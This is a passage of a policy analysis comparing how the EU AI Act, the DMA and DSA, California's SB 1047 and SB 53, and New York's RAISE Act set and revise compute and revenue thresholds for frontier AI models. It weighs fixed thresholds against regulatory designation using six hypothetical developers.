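The Commission treated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad as separate services, although their purposes are very similar. As a result, iPadOS fell below the thresholds and needed a separate investigation. Meta made the opposite argument to Apple's, saying that Messenger and Marketplace were not standalone gateways (Bellissens, 2026, *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*). Companies prefer separate services when that keeps each one below the thresholds, and a single service when separate ones would bring more duties.

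The same-purpose test would not work well for AI models. Most of a provider's language models have the same general purpose, so the test would merge models that the provider had trained separately for good reasons. A ban like Article 13's would be more useful because it could let the Commission add up the compute of two developers who had divided a training run to stay below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would have to prove why they had divided it, probably from contracts and internal messages, but it would not need to redefine what a model is.

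### The 45 million threshold in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law on online content, also has a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms and search engines that reach it must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, partly because the DSA isn't limited to the most advanced technology.

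The Commission must formally designate each service, but the threshold is otherwise fixed in effect. A company can't avoid designation by showing that its platform is harmless, so it has to dispute the number of users or the law itself.

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, disputed the Commission's count of its users. It sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only hosting the other sellers' offers makes it an online platform under the DSA. Its site had more than 83 million monthly users in the EU, but Zalando estimated from the other sellers' share of sales that only about 30 million counted. In September 2025 the General Court ruled for the Commission, holding that it could count all the users because Zalando couldn't tell which of them had seen the other sellers' offers.

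Under the ruling, a company bears the risk of its own poor records. The same principle would help the Commission with an AI provider whose logs didn't separate a model's final training run from failed experiments. Without that principle, a provider could gain by keeping worse records.

Amazon argued that online marketplaces don't create systemic risks and that the Digital Services Act's threshold violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court dismissed Amazon's case in November 2025, holding that legislators had broad discretion and could reasonably regard very large marketplaces as risky. An AI provider that challenged the 10^25 threshold only because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk would probably lose for similar reasons.

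The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. That figure was far above the threshold, but the designation still took most of a year. The designation will still apply when OpenAI replaces the model behind the service. It doesn't make OpenAI a gatekeeper under the DMA, which has its own criteria.

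### Strategic market status in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom gives its regulator more discretion. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The company must have global turnover above £25 billion or UK turnover above £1 billion. The CMA must also show that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, and exceeding either turnover figure creates no presumption that it does.

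The CMA normally has nine months to investigate, and a designation lasts five years. After designating a company, the CMA writes rules for that particular company, whereas EU gatekeepers have a standard set of duties. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation included Google's AI-generated summaries but not its Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review.

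This system is unlikely to cover a company by mistake, because the regulator examines each company in detail and bears the burden of proof. It is practical for a few companies whose position will probably last five years.

### Platforms last longer than models

The DMA is most useful to the AI Act as a model for procedure. A presumption based on numerical thresholds let the Commission designate 22 services in about nine weeks, and a quarter of the services above the thresholds still avoided designation. The cases also clarified which evidence counts and how strong it must be. The AI Act could borrow the DMA's deadline for decisions, its ban on splitting services to avoid the thresholds, and its regular reviews, which would give providers of outdated models a way out of the strictest class.

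The DMA's timetable would be much harder to copy in AI law. The case over TikTok's designation still mattered when the Advocate General's opinion came 37 months later, because TikTok was still a large social network. At fourfold growth a year, frontier training compute would have grown more than seventyfold in that time.

User numbers and turnover also measure power that a company already has, so the DMA can wait for three years of data before presuming that a position is durable. An AI model can be dangerous on the day of its release, before it has any users or revenue. Providers would replace many models before a three-year test covered them, and by then people could have misused the models or copied their weights.

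## Who may move the threshold, and when

A compute threshold can become outdated within two or three years, whereas a gatekeeper may keep its position for a decade. Someone therefore needs the power to change the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's unless Parliament or the member states object, while California and New York would have to pass a new law to change theirs. Congress took eight years to raise the $50 billion threshold for American banks, and several generations of AI models would appear in that time.

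### The Commission's power to amend 10^25

Under Article 51(3), in the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission may also supplement the benchmarks and indicators for judging capabilities. It therefore has a duty to amend the threshold, but it judges when an amendment is necessary.

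The duty would be hard to enforce because it has no deadline. In 2015, in a case brought by Sweden, the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken EU law by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, which the regulation required by 13 December 2013. A government that sued over the AI threshold would first have to prove that a revision had become necessary.

Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that may justify revising the threshold. More efficient hardware can be a reason to raise it, because more ordinary models then pass it, while better algorithms can be a reason to lower it. The Commission could respond to both by raising the threshold and adding a benchmark to identify efficient models.

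Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect if neither objects within that period, or earlier if both say they won't.

Blocking the act takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so France and Germany could not do it alone. Neither institution can rewrite the act, so if the Commission chose 10^26 and Parliament preferred 3 × 10^25, Parliament could only reject the change and wait for another. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power.

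The objection period causes little of the delay. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, they grow by about half in three months and slightly more than double in six. Most of the time since legislators settled on 10^25 in 2023 has passed without any formal proposal to change it.

### The dispute over raising it

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 of the Act already contained such a mechanism, so the experts may have wanted a more usable version. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification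 of EU digital law.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended other parts of the AI Act but left Article 51, which contains the threshold, unchanged. The Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on an internal note from February. In April, however, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The text consolidated to 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, and no delegated act changing it appears to have been published by early December.

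France and Germany have a commercial interest in a higher threshold, but there are also good reasons to raise it. The Code of Practice's drafters expected the strictest duties to fall on only a few providers. On Epoch AI's count from mid-2025, raising the threshold to 10^26 would have cut the number of models above it from 33 to two. A higher threshold would also help providers of outdated models, who currently have no clear way to escape the presumption.

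If the threshold were raised, providers of some models below it could still face the stricter duties, because those duties apply to any model that matches the most advanced ones, regardless of training compute. But fewer providers would have to notify the Commission, so the Commission would have to find more of these models itself.

Raising the threshold would therefore make designation more important, yet the Commission gave the designation criteria a low priority in its February note. It would do better to revise the threshold and the criteria together. Otherwise, it would give up information from providers before it had a settled way to replace it.

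### California's yearly recommendations

California's legislators considered letting officials change the definitions, but this did not become law. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each update. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the definition in the statute would have remained in force if the agency missed its first deadline.

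SB 1047 would also have raised its dollar thresholds each year with inflation. Developers could easily have predicted the next figure from the published inflation rate. But consumer prices have little to do with the cost of training. With inflation at 3%, the $100 million threshold would have risen to $103 million after a year. If a dollar also bought 39% more computation by then, the new threshold would have allowed about 43% more operations than the old one.

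An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes this and other amendments to opponents' concerns. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Department of Technology now recommends changes, but only the legislature can adopt them.

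The attorney general's power was open to a reasonable objection, because the same official enforces the law in court and could have widened its scope before suing a developer. Giving the power to a separate agency, as SB 1047 did, would have met that objection without requiring a new law for every change.

The department must recommend definitions that keep the law focused on the frontier. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must also prefer simple definitions that let developers know early whether they are covered. These aims conflict because a definition that follows the frontier is harder to apply in advance. If Congress adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of California's law allow. A federal threshold of 10^26 would therefore make it harder for the department to recommend a different one.

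The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing in August, and the department does not appear to have published a report by early December.

Even if the report arrives on time, California's legislature would normally pass a resulting bill by September 2027, and the bill would take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the comment period closed. At the fivefold annual rate, the largest training runs would grow almost thirteenfold in those 19 months. Legislators can act faster with a two-thirds majority.

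A separate set of proposals may overtake this review. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from an expert panel that would let the state order the shutdown of dangerous models and limit the use of AI to design new AI. The recommendations listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* include no change to the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds. But according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the panel also wants baseline standards for "all AI companies", which, taken literally, would apply well beyond frontier developers.

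National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), in which lawyers advise companies, predicts that the law's definitions will probably expand. Under its instructions, the Department of Technology could equally recommend a higher compute threshold, which would narrow the definitions.

### What New York's office can change

New York's new office for the RAISE Act can write regulations, but the thresholds are in the statute. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the office's power as adopting rules that implement the Act. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), gives additional reporting and publication requirements as examples of such rules.

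The office could probably clarify how developers should count compute or affiliates' revenue. It could not safely replace 10^26 with another number, because a court would probably find that the regulation contradicted the Act. Counting rules could still decide close cases without changing the threshold. For example, a rule that included the compute used to generate synthetic data could raise a developer's total from 9 × 10^25 to more than 10^26 operations.

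From January 2028, the office will also report on safety incidents and may recommend changes to the Act. Some legislators want changes sooner. A bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. That would include a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

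### Speed, accountability and notice

Legislatures can sometimes change thresholds faster than agencies. New York replaced the RAISE Act's cost thresholds about three months after Governor Hochul signed the act. This was unusually quick because she had negotiated the amendment with legislators beforehand. By comparison, the European Commission has had the power to change its threshold since August 2024 and hasn't used it.

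Delegated powers are useful for technical corrections that a legislature would struggle to find time for. They also make one institution clearly responsible if the threshold becomes outdated. But moving a threshold can free many companies from their duties or impose those duties on many others, and elected legislators have a stronger claim to make that choice. The EU's procedure is a reasonable compromise because the Commission makes the change and elected politicians can stop it.

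When developers start training a model, they need to know which threshold will apply to it, whoever sets that threshold. Suppose a provider trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it in January. In June, a delegated act lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24. The presumption would then apply to a finished model, and its provider could no longer protect it better during training. Article 51(3) has no transitional rule for such models, so the Commission should include one in the delegated act.

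The Commission could also decide on a fixed date each year whether to change the threshold, and publish its reasons even when it changes nothing. Developers would know when to expect a decision, and governments would find it easier to challenge inaction.

### Thresholds that move by themselves

A legislature could avoid repeated revisions by writing a threshold that adjusts automatically. Sexton (2026) argues in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that definitions of the frontier need to be dynamic because "frontier" refers to the most advanced models at a given time. The March 2025 draft of California's expert report also called for thresholds that governments could readily update "to avoid ossification" (quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, 2025).

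One option is a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute of the largest known run:

threshold = fraction × largest known training run

If the fraction is a tenth and the largest run so far used 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold does too, reaching 5 × 10^26 after one year. This would keep the number of new models covered each year fairly steady, at about 14 to 16 in Kumar and Manning's median forecast.

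The first drawback is that a developer can't tell whether the law covers it without knowing its rivals' training compute. If it had to rely on outside estimates that could be off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, the largest run could be anywhere from 4.5 × 10^26 to 2.2 × 10^27, and the threshold anywhere from 4.5 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26. A developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^26 wouldn't know whether it was above or below the threshold.

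A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by collecting the figures confidentially and publishing one threshold each January for all runs that start that year. The Commission already receives estimates from providers above 10^25 FLOP, but California would need a new reporting duty. The regulator would have to round the threshold, because otherwise anyone could multiply it by ten to get the leading developer's training compute. By December the largest run might be five times bigger, which would leave the threshold at a fiftieth of its size instead of a tenth.

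Alternatively, the law could contain a schedule of thresholds, such as 10^26 in the first year, 5 × 10^26 in the second and 2.5 × 10^27 in the third. Developers could then plan without knowing their rivals' figures, but the schedule would depend on a forecast of how fast the largest runs will grow. If they grew only threefold a year, the scheduled threshold would be almost five times too high after three years.

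The second drawback of a relative threshold is that a dangerous ability can fall out of scope without becoming any less dangerous. Suppose a developer initially needs 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that can seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and better methods then cut the necessary compute by two-thirds each year.

| Years later | Largest run | Relative threshold | Compute needed for the dangerous ability |
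|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^29 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 7.4 × 10^24 |

At the start, the law covers every model with this ability. A year later, a developer can train one with about a seventh of the compute needed to reach the threshold. After three years, the threshold is nearly 1,700 times too high to cover such a model. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would also miss it from the first year, but would be only about 14 times too high after three years. To keep covering the ability, the threshold would have to fall by two-thirds every year, and by the end it would cover an enormous number of harmless models.

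No single compute threshold can both follow the frontier and keep covering a fixed level of danger. A legislature that wants both could use a rising threshold for the most advanced models and a separate capability test for specific dangers. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can amend the threshold and add benchmarks, but it can't fully adopt this approach because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Parliament and the Council would have to change that definition to cover dangerous models that are no longer among the most advanced.

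## Predictability against resistance to gaming, compared on the same cases

Whoever sets a threshold must also decide how much to leave to an authority's judgement. A fixed number helps honest developers plan, but it also helps others avoid the law. Leaving more to the authority's judgement makes the law harder to avoid, but it also makes it harder for honest developers to plan.

### The case for a fixed threshold

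Supporters of fixed thresholds argue that a developer needs to know its duties by the time it commits money and chips, months before training begins. Schuett and colleagues add that it makes little sense to base pre-training duties on a model's capabilities, since these can emerge unpredictably during training.

This argument doesn't apply to every duty. A developer has to protect a model against theft from the first day of training, but it can write an incident-reporting procedure shortly before release. A law could use compute to decide which developers have the early duties, and test results to decide which have the later ones.

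Supporters of fixed thresholds also argue that a company's duties shouldn't depend on an official's opinion. Schuett and colleagues warn that broad principles can lead to biased or arbitrary decisions, while specific rules formally treat everyone alike. Political pressure adds to this concern. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act. Officials might then hesitate to designate an American model, whereas a fixed threshold would apply to it without an official having to decide.

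The equality is only formal, however. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides developers into two groups, so developers of nearly identical models can have very different duties. Companies can also lobby over the number. California's legislators raised their revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in a package of concessions to the bill's opponents. A fixed threshold doesn't remove this influence, but it moves most of it to the legislature, where the public can see the result and companies can't reopen the question for each model.

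Small firms are often the main reason for wanting certainty, because they can't afford lawyers to predict what an authority will do. But a small firm with an ordinary model has little to fear from a power to designate models that match the most advanced ones. The argument for certainty is much stronger for a small firm that has cheaply distilled an excellent model. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle uncertainty, since there are only a handful and they have millions of customers and market values in the billions, but such a firm may be close to the frontier without those resources.

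Fixed thresholds are also easier to enforce, because an authority doesn't have to justify each decision and a company has fewer grounds for a lawsuit like the one that freed MetLife from its designation. This advantage is smaller when a developer miscounts or lies, because the authority must then examine the developer's training records.

### The case for discretion

Supporters of discretion reply that companies can plan around any threshold they know in advance. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory tests and pollute less during them. But the software would also have fooled an official with wide discretion who relied on the same tests, so the scandal is a better argument for independent measurement than for discretion.

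A closer comparison is with companies that lawfully stay below a threshold. Some American banks limited their growth to keep their assets under $50 billion, but nobody appears to have shown that AI developers limit their compute for the same reason. Companies near a threshold also don't always stay below it. According to ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Becomes First AI Chatbot To Face Tougher EU Rules* (2026), the gaming network Roblox reported 46.6 million European users, just above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. Roblox is only one company, though, and an AI developer can shorten a training run more easily than a platform can turn users away.

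Developers have more reason to stay below a threshold when crossing it adds more duties. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* describes the 10^25 threshold as a change of regime rather than a gradual increase in duties. Legislators could weaken this incentive without giving anyone discretion by adding duties in several steps, as the Basel Committee does with bank capital. A developer would then gain less by stopping just below any one step.

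Another argument for discretion is that drafters cannot foresee every technique. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, yet the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under it in August 2026. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* explains that the Commission considered what the service does rather than its label.

That flexibility was slow. OpenAI's figures for the six months to September 2025 were already far above the threshold, but the resulting duties don't begin until January 2027, more than 15 months later. Officials may also be no better than legislators at foreseeing new techniques. Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators have limited expertise, but argue that assessing a company's safety practices is much easier than writing detailed rules for them. Judging whether a model should be covered is probably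 also easier than writing a rule for it in advance, because an official who examines a finished model doesn't have to predict which training methods will make models dangerous.

Supporters also claim that an authority that can look past the number removes the reward for staying just below it. This is true only if developers expect the authority to act. Suppose the stricter duties would cost a developer €20 million, while training a slightly weaker model to stay below the threshold would cost it €5 million in lost sales. If p is the probability of designation, staying below saves the developer an average of

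(1 − p) × €20 million − €5 million.

Occasional designations would leave the developer with most of the saving. With a 10% chance of designation, it saves €13 million on average, and the saving disappears only when the chance reaches 75%. Even a developer certain of designation may benefit from the delay, because under the AI Act a designation for equivalent capabilities imposes no duties for the period before the decision.

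Discretion also gives companies a reason to build relationships with the officials who exercise it. Schuett and colleagues warn that industry could capture regulators, who depend on companies for expertise and information. A Commission official told Soares's publication that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers. That dialogue may give the office better evidence or make officials reluctant to designate companies they work with regularly.

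Principles also risk unequal treatment. Schuett and colleagues note that they allow a regulator to treat companies differently according to their compliance history. A regulator can sensibly use that history to decide whom to inspect, but it is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous.

### Six developers under five rules

Applying different rules to the same developers makes these arguments easier to judge. The comparison below uses the AI Act, SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act (treated together because their thresholds are the same), and SB 1047 as if Governor Newsom had signed it. It also uses two hypothetical laws. One covers every AI developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The other has no threshold and no duty to notify, so it covers a model only after an authority designates it.

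The six developers are also invented, and all of them sell their models in the EU, California and New York unless stated otherwise:

- a large laboratory with $20 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP
- a start-up with no revenue yet and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP
- a company with $100 million in revenue whose distilled model equals the best on the market, with a counted total of 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP
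- a software company with $3 billion in revenue and a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP that is far behind the leaders
- a biotechnology firm with $30 million in revenue and a specialised biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP
- a company with $800 million in revenue that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a leading model that actually took 1.3 × 10^25

In the AI Act column, "covered" means that the model is in the strictest class.

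| Developer | AI Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | SB 1047 | Revenue alone | Designation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Covered | Full duties | Covered | Covered | Covered after a decision |
| Start-up | Covered | Not subject to the full duties | Covered | Not covered | Covered after a decision |
| Distilled model | Covered in law, but the Commission must find it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered after a decision |
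| Model far behind | Covered until a rebuttal succeeds | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Biology model | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on the law's definition of a model |
| False report | Covered in law, but the Commission must find out | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered after a decision |

Only the large laboratory gets much the same answer everywhere, although under designation alone it owes nothing until the authority acts.

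The rules treat the start-up differently because they measure different things. The AI Act and SB 1047 base coverage on the training run, which would cost about $280 million, assuming chips cost $2 an hour and run at 40% of their maximum speed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also depend on revenue, which the start-up doesn't have. If the start-up used the model only for its own research, the AI Act would no longer cover the model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 52 Procedure*, excludes models used for research before they reach the market. In California, the start-up would still be a frontier developer, because it has trained the model.

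The distilled model is the case that best supports discretion. It is as capable as any model on the market, but its compute and its developer's revenue fall below the fixed thresholds. The AI Act covers it even without a designation because its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Article 52, read literally, also requires its developer to notify the Commission, but the Commission's guidelines treat compute as the only trigger for notification, so much depends in practice on the Commission noticing the model.

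A low threshold burdens the developer of the model that is far behind, which has to notify the Commission, try to rebut the presumption, and meet the stricter duties until it succeeds. ByteDance failed to rebut a similar presumption for TikTok, which suggests that the evidence must be very strong, though a model that trails the leaders on nearly every test should meet that standard. The same developer has no duties under SB 53 or SB 1047, but a revenue threshold covers it because of its other products.

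Almost none of the rules cover the biology model. An authority with discretion can disregard a compute threshold, but it can designate only what fits the definition in its law. The AI Act lets the Commission designate only general-purpose models, which excludes the biology model and would probably exclude the protein model ESM3 too. President Biden's executive order would have required a report on the biology model because it set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. When legislators know which specialised field worries them, a second fixed threshold may work better than a general power to designate.

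The false report breaks the law only in the EU. Recital 113, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, relies on the AI Office's monitoring and on alerts from the scientific panel to discover such models. A law based on revenue alone has the advantage of covering the company whatever it says about compute, but it would also cover the company if its model were harmless.

### Scoring the rules

We can score the rules if we assume that a good law would fully cover the large laboratory, the start-up, the distilled model and the company with the false report, and leave out the model that is far behind. We do not score the biology model because nobody has tested how dangerous it is.

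| Rule | Correct results before any official decision | Correct results if officials act quickly and well |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| SB 1047 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Revenue alone | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Designation alone | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The AI Act gets only two results right at first. The distilled model and the false report go unnoticed, and the model that is far behind has duties it shouldn't have. Good officials can correct all three errors under the Act, but they can't correct any under the fixed thresholds.

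These scores exaggerate the advantage of discretion, because some of the differences come from the numbers chosen for the examples. If the company in the last example had reported 9 × 10^25 FLOP for a run of 1.3 × 10^26, SB 1047 would have legally covered it, and a competent investigator could have proved that. SB 1047 would then classify four of the five cases correctly, missing only the distilled model. The comparison also has one distilled model for every large laboratory, while a country might have hundreds of ordinary developers for each one that deserves designation. A fixed threshold would correctly exclude those ordinary developers with almost no effort.

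The fixed thresholds are also more predictable. Under SB 1047, all six developers could tell before training whether they would be covered, unless their estimated cost was close to $100 million. SB 53 is nearly as clear, although a fast-growing company may not know what its revenue will be next year. Under the AI Act, the large laboratory and the start-up know that the stricter duties will apply. The software company knows that it must notify the Commission but not whether its rebuttal will succeed, and the developer of the distilled model can't be sure how good its model will be. Under designation alone, none of the six knows for certain whether it will be covered.

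### Making a presumption with designation work

A presumption backed by designation can combine the advantages of a fixed threshold and discretion. Developers with leading models well above 10^25 FLOP know their duties in advance, without anyone having to decide their case. Developers below the threshold lose some certainty because the Commission may still designate their models. But most of that uncertainty affects developers whose models are close to the best, and they are likely to know how their models compare once they have tested them.

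The same arrangement can also combine the disadvantages. If the Commission is slow to answer rebuttals and never designates anyone, the arrangement will work like a fixed threshold but with more paperwork. Developers of outdated models will keep duties they shouldn't have, and efficient models will escape coverage.

Staffing largely determines which of these happens. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold. If 30 providers a year submitted serious rebuttals and each took two officials three months, the work would require 15 full-time staff. That is more than two-fifths of the 36 people who worked in the frontier model assessment unit in July, and it doesn't include the work of looking for models below the threshold. The Commission can get scientific advice from its panel and from its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate (Business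 Today, *EU's AI Act goes live*), but officials would still have to write the decisions and defend them in court. Raising the threshold would free some of them to look for efficient models.

Decisions on rebuttals also need a deadline, which the European Commission's text of Article 52 doesn't set. Forty-five working days, as in the Digital Markets Act, would be a reasonable start, but the law should also specify what happens if the Commission misses it. If a missed deadline meant acceptance, providers could gain by sending weak arguments to an overworked office. Treating it as a rejection that the provider could challenge in court would be safer.

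Early decisions are especially valuable because they affect what developers expect. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares's publication that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years". Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. In the earlier example, a developer that raised its estimate of the chance of designation from 10% to 80% would no longer gain by staying below the threshold.

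For the same reason, the Commission should publish its decisions on rebuttals and designations, with reasons. The public list that Article 52 requires won't show why a model is on it or what evidence kept another one off. If the Commission published its reasons for accepting a rebuttal for a model 30 percentage points behind the leaders and rejecting one for a model 5 points behind, the next provider could predict its own result much better. Over time, the published decisions would give developers some of the certainty of a fixed threshold. They would also let outsiders check whether the Commission treated similar models alike, whatever the provider's nationality or political connections.

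The Commission has disclosed less so far. It hasn't named the companies that received its requests for information in August, though Arab 48 reports that they included Chinese ones. Secrecy is easier to defend at that stage, because a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. It is harder to justify for a decision on coverage, which settles a company's duties and shows competitors how the Commission interprets the law.

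Publication would also help developers who want to avoid the rules, since they would learn which test results keep a model out of the strictest class. The Commission could limit this by publishing the types of test it used and how far the model trailed the leading models, while keeping the test questions secret and replacing them regularly.
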